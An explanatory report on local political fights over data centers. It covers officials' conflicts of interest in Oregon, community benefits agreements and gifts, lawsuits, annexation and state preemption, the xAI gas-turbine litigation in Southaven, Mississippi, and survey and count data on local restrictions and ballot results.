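Officials may also gain personally from a company's growth. Under Oregon law, an official has a potential conflict of interest if a public decision could bring them a financial gain or loss, and an actual conflict if it certainly would. Officials must publicly announce either kind, and those with an actual conflict must generally stay out of the discussion and the vote.

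In Morrow County, where Amazon has received large tax breaks, the conflict of interest involved a fiber-optic company called Windwave. It belonged to Inland Development Corporation, a nonprofit formed in 2004 to bring fast internet to public institutions in the area. Inland's board included the Port of Morrow's general manager, two port commissioners and a county commissioner. In 2018 these four officials were among the buyers who paid $2.6 million for Windwave, according to GovTech. Windwave served Amazon's data centers, and the officials' public bodies negotiated with Amazon over taxes and land.

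Oregon Today News' *Amazon paid Oregon officials' company more than $100M* (2026) reports that Amazon paid the company, Windwave, more than $100 million from 2019 through 2022. That revenue is nearly forty times what the owners had paid for the company, though their profit would be smaller. All four officials had a role in awarding tax breaks that have saved Amazon more than $435 million.

The state has pursued the matter in two ways, through its ethics commission and through the courts.

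| Date | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ethics complaint against Gary Neal, the port's former general manager | The commission overruled its staff and dismissed it |
| June 2024 | Ethics complaint against Jerry Healy, Marvin Padberg and Don Russell, the three former commissioners | Each agreed to pay $2,000 and denied wrongdoing |
| July 2025 | State lawsuit against eight people and three companies | Still pending in August 2026 |
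| March 2026 | Ruling on whether the lawsuit could proceed | A circuit judge allowed it |

Neal's lawyers had argued that he took no action on Amazon's tax breaks, because there was no formal vote and he said nothing. The commission's investigator thought that joining in a consensus still created a conflict. OPB's *Oregon attorney general alleges Morrow County officials enriched themselves* (2025) reports that when the commission fined the other three, it found they had not acknowledged that they could benefit personally from Amazon's expansion. The fines were small compared with the sums involved. Bend Bulletin's *Former Oregon officials will pay $2,000 each to settle ethics complaint* (2024) reports that investigators could say only, at the time, that the Amazon deals had brought Windwave at least several hundred thousand dollars.

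The lawsuit concerns the purchase of Windwave more than the tax breaks. The attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the buyers knew Windwave was about to become far more valuable, negotiated an artificially low price with the nonprofit they were supposed to be serving, and then charged the nonprofit more for internet service. He also alleges that State Representative Greg Smith helped them plan how to conceal this. Smith denies the allegation, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon state Rep. Greg Smith will pay $12K* (2026).

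Amazon is not a defendant, and the ethics commission did not investigate it. Amazon says it followed standard procurement rules. It needed fiber service in a remote county, and Windwave was already providing it before the officials bought the company. Neighboring Umatilla County also gave Amazon tax exemptions, so officials with no stake in Windwave might well have approved Morrow's. On the public evidence, this is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires intent by the industry. Amazon may have had friendlier negotiators without arranging it. Residents were still worse off, because the people bargaining for their tax revenue would earn more if Amazon kept building.

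### Bribes, contracts and gifts

A bribe is something of value that a person gives or promises an official in return for an official act. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of an Indiana mayor who had taken $13,000 from a truck company after the city bought its trucks. Six justices held that the federal statute he was convicted under covers payments the parties agree on before the official act, but not rewards given afterward without such an agreement. State and local ethics rules may still forbid those rewards.

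Payments from data center companies usually go to governments, schools or households, so they raise a different problem from the mayor's $13,000.

| Payment | Who receives it | What the company gets | Can the community insist on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Public bodies | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Community benefits agreement | A government or fund that the contract names | Whatever the contract grants | Yes, in court, as far as the contract allows |
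| Gift | A department, school or household | Goodwill | Usually not before the company has paid |
| Bribe | An official | A favorable decision | No, and both sides have committed a crime |

A council's approval of a project in exchange for money can cause legal trouble, even if the money is for a public purpose. Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law told the news outlet NOTUS that officials can reach binding agreements on benefits connected to the harm a project may do, such as limits on water use or money for emergency services. He added that informal donations aren't always enforceable (Hoplamazian, *Want an animal shelter?*).

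A community benefits agreement puts a developer's promises to a community in a contract. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one in late 2025 with the developers of two AI data center campuses. The developers owe $10 million to a community foundation, $10 million to a clean energy fund and $250,000 for planning. A letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, secures the money. The campuses may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day and must run entirely on clean energy. The developers must report their energy use every year. Before they can sell the land, they must pass their obligations on to the buyer. The agreement includes no tax abatement.

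Some of Lancaster's terms are weak. The contract sets no decibel limit on noise, the city can call for a noise test only once every two years, and the parties postponed their plans for hiring and electronic waste. The Federation of American Scientists compared Lancaster's agreement with nine others and found that only Lancaster's centered on community benefits. In Pima County, Arizona, the sums are projections, and the developer may spend the money as it chooses. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a betterment fund while giving up an estimated $529 million in tax rebates over 20 years. A binding contract can therefore still be a poor bargain. Enforcement is also mostly theoretical, because several officials and others the federation interviewed knew of no data center that had ever closed.

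Contracts do have one political advantage over gifts, since they fix the company's payments in advance. Warrenton, Missouri's agreement gives the county sheriff's department $45 million over 15 years. If that money came as an annual donation, the sheriff would have reason to worry about every dispute with the developer. Under the contract, the department is still owed the money if the sheriff enforces the law against the company.

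Companies usually want something lasting in return for what they give. Frederick County, Maryland, expects more than $110 million from a developer for schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects. In exchange, the county froze its zoning rules for the developer during construction, and any later law that restricts the project would count as a breach. Unusually, the developer must also publicly support state legislation to tax data center equipment, so in this case a local government is dictating a company's position on a political issue.

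### Ten million dollars for a swimming pool

Saline, Michigan, received a gift from data center companies after the dispute over their project had ended. The data center, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, is in neighboring Saline Township, which allowed it in a lawsuit settlement. Once the project was certain, Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, invited Oracle and the other companies to lunch and showed them the city's aging recreation center. On the Friday before the groundbreaking, they offered $10 million toward renovating it. OpenAI was among the donors.

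The companies already had approval for the project when they made the gift, and it had come from a different government, so the gift did not buy it. The gift equaled about 0.02 percent of the campus's $43 billion cost. Marl called it an obvious attempt to win favor in Saline, but he doubts that it worked, since he still hears from residents who want to stop the project. Still, future mayors who want something for the city know they can ask the donors.

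Hoplamazian reports that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion, got $50,000 bonuses from Meta, but does not explain whether Meta donated the money or the school board paid it out of taxes on the project. A school board answers to voters for how it spends tax revenue, but if the money was a gift, teachers who hope for another have reason to stay on good terms with Meta. Either way, a bonus that large probably gives a rural parish's teachers a personal reason to like the project.

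NorthPoint Development, which wants to build a data center for Amazon in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered to pay every household $10,000 if the project was allowed to go ahead. Some residents compared the offer to a bribe. Paying residents is legally different from paying officials, but the distinction is less clear here because the township supervisors must live in the township, so their households would presumably have qualified too.

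In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than the department's annual budget, because of concerns in the community. County commissioner Steve Talburt says Google also offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in lieu of taxes. When the commissioners pushed back, Google left the county out of the tax agreement. It could do so because the city of Sand Springs had annexed the site and was willing to make a deal. A Google contractor later offered Talburt money for county schools or infrastructure, and he declined.

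The fire department's refusal cost it a year's income and did not stop the project. Talburt's county lost its payments as well. Officials and volunteers could say no to Google, but Google could find another government to bargain with.

### Whether money changes minds

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 American adults in June 2026 on whether they would favor a data center in their area. About 65 percent were opposed, and fewer than one in five were in favor. The researchers asked the 2,642 who did not support one how large a one-time tax rebate for every local resident would have to be for them to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, and among people in households earning more than $150,000 it was $50,000. Twenty-two percent of non-supporters would accept only sums above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone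 in a county of median size would cost about $240 million.

Four months later, Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported a poll of 2,500 registered voters that was less favorable to developers. A majority said they would refuse any one-time cash payment in exchange for a data center near them, and the median amount among the rest was again around $10,000. Opinion may have hardened over the summer, but the wording also differed. Heatmap News asked about cash and told people they could refuse any amount, whereas the Virginia researchers described a tax rebate that the local government negotiated.

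NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township happened to match the median price in both surveys, but some residents found it insulting. The prices people give in surveys are a poor guide to how they react when a developer makes a real offer, especially if they suspect the developer's motives.

An experiment by the same Virginia institute helps explain the suspicion. It randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of home: a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from the facility. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center, and that they expected data centers to benefit their town the least of the four. When asked to write down their thoughts, a third of the warehouse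 group mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15 percent of the data center group mentioned them, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical.

Participants also rated data center developers as the most likely to break promises and to harm a community to get ahead. People who expect a company to break its word have little reason to value its promise of a future payment. Lancaster's letter of credit addresses that worry because receiving the money does not depend on trusting the developer.

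Other polls suggest that promises about a project's effects do change opinions. Chalfant's *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (October 2026) reported that support for statewide moratoria softened when AI companies promised to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that learning about community benefits such as infrastructure and local jobs moved voters toward support by a net 28 points. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that opposition to a local data center fell from 57 to 38 percent when the project came with AI safety rules.

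The AI Policy Institute favors regulating AI, and its result supports that position. The Rainey Center was testing arguments in favor of data centers. In both polls, people heard an appealing condition and immediately said whether it changed their view. Residents at a hearing also hear from opponents and have to judge whether the company will keep its word.

### Money in elections

Payments to residents became a national campaign issue in the fall of 2026. On October 21, President Donald Trump urged companies to pay communities a data center "dividend", modeled on Alaska's yearly payments to residents from oil revenue. Democrats, who had campaigned heavily against data centers, then won the midterm elections decisively. Heatmap News interprets the result as a sign that the dividend failed to persuade voters, though many other issues affect a national election.

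AI firms and their backers raised large sums for that election cycle, mainly for contests above the local level. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state races in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation. These groups focused mostly on AI laws, which Congress and state legislatures write.

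County commissions and township boards, which vote on many data centers, are much cheaper to influence. Candidates for these offices often raise only a few thousand dollars and report it to a local or state election office. A developer could outspend everyone else in such a race with an amount too small to show up in national totals.

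## What happens when a community refuses

Some local governments vote against a data center. The developer can then look for another site or ask another public body to undo or bypass the refusal, such as a court, a neighboring city, a state legislature or the federal government. Firms have tried all four routes since 2025.

### A lawsuit in Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, hosts part of OpenAI's Stargate program even though its board voted against the project. The developer, Related Digital, needed the board to rezone 575 acres of farmland. On September 10, 2025, the board refused by four votes to one. According to Planet Detroit, the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the township's fire and emergency services were not ready for it.

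Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. On October 1, three weeks after refusing the rezoning, the board voted 4-1 to settle. Three of the four members who had opposed the rezoning voted for the settlement, and the fourth, township supervisor James Marion, voted no again. Two weeks later a county judge signed a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order.

The lawsuit accused the township of exclusionary zoning. The first laws against such zoning targeted rules that kept poorer and minority residents out of wealthy areas. Courts usually defer to a local government that turns down a rezoning. But Michigan law bars a township from completely excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the township or the surrounding area, unless the township has no suitable place for it. Saline Township's code had an industrial category that would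 have allowed a data center, but no land was zoned that way, and the township's future land use map set none aside. The complaint called the category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

In court, Related Digital would have had to show a need for a data center in that area, and the township could have argued that farmland with a small fire service was unsuitable for one. The board settled before a judge considered these arguments.

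The township's lawyers had said the case would be hard to win, according to Marion, and the landowners were preparing to add a claim for damages. Planet Detroit reports that one resident, Tim Bruneau, thought the lawyers had frightened the board by citing a community farther north that owed $50 million after losing a zoning case. Fred Lucas, one of those lawyers, had called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible". The same amount would come to about $22,000 per resident in Saline Township. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and thought that a township that lost in court would get none of the protections it could obtain by settling.

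The board got better terms than the developer, Related Digital, had proposed before the vote. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* lists that proposal, and the consent judgment included what the board had asked for.

| One-time payment | Developer's offer | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland preservation fund | $2 million | $4 million |
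| Community investment fund | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fire services | $5 million | $8 million |
| Total | $9 million | $14 million |

The data center may occupy 250 of the 575 acres and may not use water for cooling. Its noise may not exceed 55 decibels, a limit that Lancaster's agreement lacks. The terms the board approved also required the company to repair neighbors' wells if its water use dried them up, and to post a bond of $5 million to $10 million for restoring the land if the site stood unused for five years. Another clause forbids a sale to a tax-exempt owner, which protects the tax revenue. Related Digital expects that revenue to be at least $1.6 million a year for the township through 2039 and $8 million a year for local schools.

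Bruneau thought the township should have asked for far more or refused to settle, and called the money "probably a joke" for the developer. Planet Detroit put the project's cost at $7 billion in early 2026, while Hoplamazian put it at $43 billion that September. The $14 million is 0.2 percent of the first figure and 0.03 percent of the second. The lower figure probably leaves out most of the computers, since Epoch AI estimated the cost of the slightly smaller Abilene campus at $31.2 billion.

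### The residents' challenge

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, asked the court to let her join the case and contest the settlement. She alleged that the board had violated the state's open-meetings law by voting on the settlement in private. Her lawyer, Robby Dube, added that the judgment amounted to a kind of conditional zoning that the township's ordinance forbids.

In early 2026, Judge Julia Owdziej refused to let residents reopen the settlement. She said that nobody has a right to intervene in a closed case and that the request came months too late. A video showed that the board had voted in public, although the minutes suggested a closed vote. The landowners' lawyer, Alan Greene, told the court that the developers had already paid the electric utility a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of equipment.

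Residents might also have stopped the project by referendum, since Michigan voters can petition for one when a township changes its zoning. On January 14 the board changed the site's zoning from agricultural to industrial, saying the court had ordered it. It reversed the change after the township attorney, David Landry, explained that a court cannot order a township to zone land in a particular way. The consent judgment allowed the data center regardless of the zoning map. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* reports that the reversal left residents with nothing to petition against. Related Digital said the board had never rezoned the land, only corrected its map. Haushalter and others had also filed a second suit over the township's handling of the zoning change and a construction permit. Construction was under way by September.

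Related Digital and the landowners used state law to make the board reverse itself. The court approved the agreement and later protected it from residents' challenges, but it never found that the township had broken the law. This comes closer to political control than most siting disputes do, because Marion says most of the township opposed the project and the board still gave way. OpenAI and Oracle were not parties to the suit. During the dispute, Related Digital described its client only as a "large American publicly-traded technology company".

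Lucas said that other communities may be better able to resist, because Saline Township's trouble came largely from having no industrial land. A township that has already set aside a suitable industrial site is harder to accuse of shutting industry out, and it can choose where industry goes. Lucas hoped that the data center would protect Saline Township against the next such claim.

### A neighboring city in Oklahoma

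Annexation was how Chicago absorbed George Pullman's company town. In Oklahoma it moved a Google data center site out of a county's hands.

The site is in Osage County, northwest of Tulsa. Sand Springs, a city mostly in the next county, annexed the land and then negotiated with Google over taxes and contributions to community projects. Under Oklahoma law, a city can generally annex adjacent land only if the owners of most of the acreage consent. The county commissioners and the neighbors have no vote. An owner who hopes to sell to a developer has good reason to consent.

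Once the city had the land, Google could leave Osage County out of the tax agreement. Hoplamazian reports that county commissioner Steve Talburt also refused to sign nondisclosure agreements about the project despite pressure from Google.

The city's decision therefore replaced the county's, and neighbors who live outside Sand Springs cannot vote out its council. But the county commissioners had objected to the project's terms without banning it, so the county mainly lost bargaining power. Opponents have gone to court, and by September 2026 the project was the subject of three lawsuits, one involving a complaint about the government's lack of transparency.

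This route requires a willing neighboring city. If the land already belongs to a city, the company may need that city to release it first. SpaceX needed Brownsville to do this and offered the city up to $220 million for water projects.

### States that take the decision away

A state can make a local refusal impossible before anyone votes. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government takes a decision away from a lower one.

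West Virginia's 2025 Power Generation and Consumption Act lets the state certify "high impact" data centers and microgrids, which are local power systems that can run apart from the main grid. Counties and cities may not apply their zoning, noise, lighting or other land use rules to a certified project. A county could not, for example, require a certified data center to be at least half a mile from the nearest house.

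The act also leaves the host county only 30 percent of the property tax revenue from a certified data center. Another 50 percent goes to a fund for cutting the state's personal income tax, 10 percent to the other counties, and 10 percent to state funds for economic development and the electric grid.

Supporters of preemption can argue that a data center benefits the whole state, so a few hundred neighbors should not be able to stop it. West Virginia's tax split follows the same reasoning by spreading the revenue across the state. But the noise and traffic stay in the host county, which has lost the power to limit them and most of the tax revenue that could compensate for them. Because the county keeps only 30 percent of the revenue, however, it is less likely to become fiscally dependent on the project and so has less to fear from displeasing the company.

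Residents can still take their objections to the state. In Tucker County, a mountain county that relies on tourism, a company called Fundamental Data applied in 2025 for an air permit for a gas-fired plant that could power a data center. The company blacked out much of the application, which many residents opposed. The state's environmental department approved the permit that August, and the nearby towns of Thomas and Davis had no vote on it.

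West Virginia's legislature overrode the counties for every future project. Companies had wanted predictable rules, but Governor Patrick Morrisey also campaigned for the law as a way to compete with other states. Preemption can also favor opponents of data centers. New York's statewide moratorium stops projects even in towns that want them, and Maine's would have stopped the one in Jay.

Britain's national government can override a local refusal too, but it does so one project at a time. If an English council refuses planning permission, the developer can appeal to a national inspectorate. The minister responsible for planning can take over the appeal, or "call in" an application and decide it before the council does. In July 2025 the minister then in charge, Angela Rayner, approved a data center near Iver, west of London, that Buckinghamshire Council had refused.

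Two campaign groups challenged that decision over its environmental effects, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the court should quash the permission. Since then, developers in England have also been able to ask for a data center to go through the national process for major infrastructure, in which the council gives its views and a minister decides.

A British minister who approves a particular site must give reasons, and opponents can contest them in court. West Virginia's law leaves no local decision to reverse, so no one has to explain why a particular county's objections should be overridden. But English residents can't veto a data center any more than West Virginians can, and a minister who wants more computing capacity can keep approving sites as long as each decision is properly documented.

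### The gas turbines in Southaven

In Southaven, Mississippi, residents and the civil rights organization NAACP objected, but the city government did not. The state sided with the company, and then the federal government did too.

xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, runs a gas plant in Southaven to power its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that the plant's turbines needed no air permits. It called them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The number later reached 69.

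The company also applied for permits for 41 permanent turbines. Opponents have fought the two sets separately.

| | Trailer-mounted turbines | Permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 69 | 41 |
| Air permit | None | State board approved it in March 2026 |
| Who decided | State environmental department | State permit board |
| Opponents' challenge | Federal lawsuit, April 14 | Appeal to the board, April 9 |
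| Latest decision | Judge rejected the exemption on October 30 | Board upheld the permit in November |

A couple of hundred people attended the February hearing on the permanent turbines, and none spoke in favor, Rozier (2026) reports. The decision was up to a board of seven appointees from state agencies, who do not answer to Southaven's voters. Stribling (2026) reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that the board approved the permit unanimously three weeks later. The NAACP and two other groups appealed. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the board upheld its decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10.

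The lawsuit over the trailer-mounted turbines is a citizen suit, which lets private people enforce a federal law when regulators do not. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires large stationary sources to get permits before they are built. The NAACP argues that the Southaven plant is such a source, even though its turbines are on trailers. When the NAACP sued, the plant had at least 27 turbines that could generate 495 megawatts, and the complaint estimated that they could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines until xAI obtained permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Halting the turbines would hurt xAI far more than the penalties, since a year of maximum penalties for one violation would total about $45 million and xAI plans to spend $20 billion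 on a data center in Southaven.

### The national security argument

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then have the judge dismiss it. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department starts from a clause of the Clean Air Act that lets the government intervene in a citizen suit at any time. A plaintiff can normally drop its own case before the defendant has answered, so the government claimed that, as a plaintiff, it could drop the NAACP's case too. It added that the penalties go to the federal treasury and that Article II of the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so a private group could not continue a case against the executive's wishes.

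The government wanted the case dismissed for national security reasons, but its legal argument did not depend on them. In a declaration, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), described xAI's model Grok as one of three suitable for critical work on the military's classified networks. Stanley said Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, a campaign against Iran. Shortages of energy or computing capacity would badly affect many of the department's tools. The Justice Department also told the judge that she had no role in reviewing these reasons. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in support, and the state warned that a shutdown would disrupt its economy.

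The security claim about Grok is plausible, but it does not show that Grok needs unpermitted turbines. The NAACP wanted xAI to obtain permits and install pollution controls. On July 30, six weeks after the motion, the company and the state announced an agreement to remove the trailer-mounted turbines. An immediate shutdown would still have been harder on xAI than the agreement, which gives it time to install the permanent ones. If a court accepted the government's argument, the executive could end any citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, and no judge could review whether its reasons were good.

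### The October rulings

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government into the case but refused to let it dismiss the suit. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would allow the dismissal, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. She reasoned that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to act, as quoted in Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

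The structure of the Clean Air Act supports Brown. The act already lets regulators block a citizen suit by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss their suits. The Clean Air Act has no such clause.

In September, before Brown ruled, the government appealed as though Brown's silence were a refusal. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case, telling the appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. The appeals court denied the pause, and Brown later called the appeal premature, according to the Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

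On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown did not consider the turbines exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the state had told xAI they were exempt but said its view did not bind the court. She also rejected the company's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs seek penalties for harm to themselves and do not exercise the government's power.

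The state regulator has not changed its position. It told Mississippi Today that it was not a party to the case, that the order did not bind it, and that it would review its policies once the litigation ended (Rozier, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

### What the state has required

The July agreement calls for xAI to start removing the 69 turbines in August 2026 and finish by July 2027, according to Begeek's *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027* (2026). The state also let some of them run for five months beyond the original 12 because the permanent turbines were late. It had exempted the turbines partly because they were temporary, so the extension stretched the definition of "temporary" to suit the company.

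The same department has been stricter about water. In July 2026 its inspectors found that xAI had begun construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits required to keep polluted runoff out of streams. At the planned data center site, the last such permit had expired in 2023. The department said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million. The department is evidently willing to penalize xAI, at least where the penalty does not threaten the data center's power.

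### What is still undecided

Brown has not ruled on whether xAI must pay penalties under the Clean Air Act, and neither October ruling shut the turbines down. On October 23, the Justice Department filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The government or the company could also appeal. The water penalties were still under negotiation in early November. In June, Southaven residents filed a separate class action over turbine noise, which they blame for lower property values and a worse quality of life (Mississippi Free Press, 2026).

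Mississippi overrode its residents by exempting one set of turbines and granting permits for the other. The federal executive then tried to override the NAACP's right to sue, but a federal judge stopped it. Both governments' decisions benefited xAI, but the state acted because it wanted the investment, and the federal executive acted because the military wanted Grok. If removal stays on schedule, the trailer-mounted turbines will be gone by July 2027, possibly before the courts decide whether they were legal.

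## How often communities win

Saline Township and Southaven drew national attention because the projects went ahead despite strong local opposition. Such cases can't show how often opponents lose, partly because a developer that quietly gives up makes less news. Counts of projects, votes and public meetings across the United States are a better measure, and by most of them opponents do well.

### Restrictions and the projects they met

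In the largest count, from November 2026, Miklian collected 2,191 data center projects and matched them by county to local government restrictions. Through October 2026 there were 603 moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties, 534 of them from that year. The total is approximate because the compilers had marked 234 of the records for further checking. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, a survey based on an earlier version of the same records, warned that local governments were adopting, extending and replacing moratoria almost every week.

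Miklian then asked whether a project announcement makes a restriction more likely, following 2,781 counties month by month until each adopted its first one. In a typical month, about one county in a thousand did. In the month of a county's first project announcement and the five months after it, the rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or roughly 18 more counties per thousand each month. Over the next six months the increase was only 0.38 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Miklian compared counties in the same calendar month, so the national turn against data centers in 2026 does not by itself explain the jump. However, developers choose when to announce, and some do so only after residents have found out.

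Most of the 445 counties had no data center project on record when they acted.

| Project history when the county first adopted a restriction | Counties |
|---|---|
| No project recorded at any time | 256 |
| Project already announced | 147 |
| Project recorded only later | 9 |
| Order unclear | 33 |

Most counties that adopted a restriction had no project, partly because there are 2,519 counties without a project and only 703 with one. Counties with a project were still more likely to adopt a restriction, at about 27 percent against 10 percent. Councils also have good reason to act early, when no applicant is waiting and no landowner has a sale to lose. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, reports that the council president of Merrillville, Indiana, defended a one-year moratorium as a chance to "learn from a project developing right next door". Some of the 256 counties that adopted a restriction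 without a listed project may also have been reacting to rumors, since a project kept as secret as the one in Claremore, Oklahoma, would not be listed.

Miklian also found signs that restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition groups are active. Five of the 54 county-months that followed a neighbor's adoption ended in a restriction, a rate far above normal. With so few cases, the estimate's margin of error includes no effect.

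A restriction adopted before any company arrives is weak evidence against company control, because no company was pressing the council to decide otherwise. What happens to existing projects is a harder test.

### Sixteen percent against 47

Of the 898 projects for which Miklian had both the county and the month of announcement, 110 were in counties that adopted a restriction in that month or the next five. By October 2026 developers had started building 16 percent of those 110, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

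| Projects | Number | Started | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction in the county | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points fewer |
| Of these, opposition on record before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points fewer |
| Of these, no opposition on record before it | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points fewer |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | Comparison group |

Most of the gap between 16 and 47 percent comes from the projects' ages. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground on those, while many of the other projects had had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size in megawatts, the gap fell from 31 points to 7.89.

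That smaller difference is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more. Because the range includes zero, early restrictions may have made no difference to construction. Miklian repeated the comparison with windows of three, nine and twelve months, and each estimate also showed fewer starts, with an interval that included zero. Only 15 of the restricted projects had a full year of follow-up, so another year of data should help.

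Even if the estimate were reliable, it would not show whether the restrictions stopped the projects. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects that the study treats as restricted, or 22 percent, compared with 9 percent of the others. Ten of those 24 cancellations came before the restriction, six in the same month and eight after it. A project with no financing or no power connection can fail whatever the council does. The study also matches projects to restrictions by county, so it counts a site as restricted even if the moratorium applies only to a city elsewhere in the county.

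Miklian found that restrictions worked better where residents had not already organized, the opposite of what he or she had expected. Where the records showed opposition before the restriction, projects started almost as often as unrestricted ones. One explanation is that residents organize in response to a permit application, which is too late because most moratoria cover only new applications. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting continue. Miklian's records of opposition are also uneven, so some of the 39 counties listed as quiet may have had opposition.

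Miklian concludes that residents can stop a data center, and that their chances are best if they act before the announcement or within six months of it. After permitting, they can mostly just bargain over terms. The evidence for this later limit is stronger than the evidence for acting early, since the study does not firmly establish that early restrictions reduce construction.

### Officials and residents at the same meetings

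Testing for political control requires knowing whether residents and officials want different things. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, looked for the answer in nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states from 2007 to 2026. They used a keyword search to find 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers, made better transcripts of those meetings, and divided the relevant parts into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences each.

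The researchers coded 128 passages by hand for topic, speaker and tone, then gave them as examples to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which coded the rest. The share of meetings that mentioned data centers rose from under 1 percent in early 2023 to nearly 10 percent in spring 2026, while casinos, sports arenas and drug treatment clinics drew about as much attention as before.

The favorable share of the discussion about data centers exceeded the unfavorable share by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, but the unfavorable share was ahead by about 60 points where members of the public did more than three quarters of the talking. Speakers were most positive about jobs and economic development and most negative about air quality and noise.

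The model's coding of whether a speaker was an official matched the researchers' only 74 percent of the time. It seldom labeled a negative passage as positive, but the researchers tested it on the same 128 passages they had given it as examples, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The comparison is also between different meetings, and unpopular projects draw more residents, so part of the gap may reflect the projects rather than the speakers. People who attend hearings tend to feel strongly, so their views may not be typical of residents.

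Surveys suggest that opposition to data centers is real but smaller than it appears at hearings. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez surveyed 2,187 people in March 2026 for *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (2026). Fifty-two percent supported a ban on data centers at the national, state or county level, while 32 percent supported a data center proposed for their own county. About 10 percent supported both, apparently without noticing the conflict.

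Whether a community restricts data centers depends on more than public opinion. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but twelve counties in Michigan had adopted bans, compared with only one in Texas. Mural reports that officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene.

### The ballots of November 2026

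On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centers, by Miklian's count, and the side against data centers won all of them. Its share of the vote ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2. Of the 38 jurisdictions Miklian could match to 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican.

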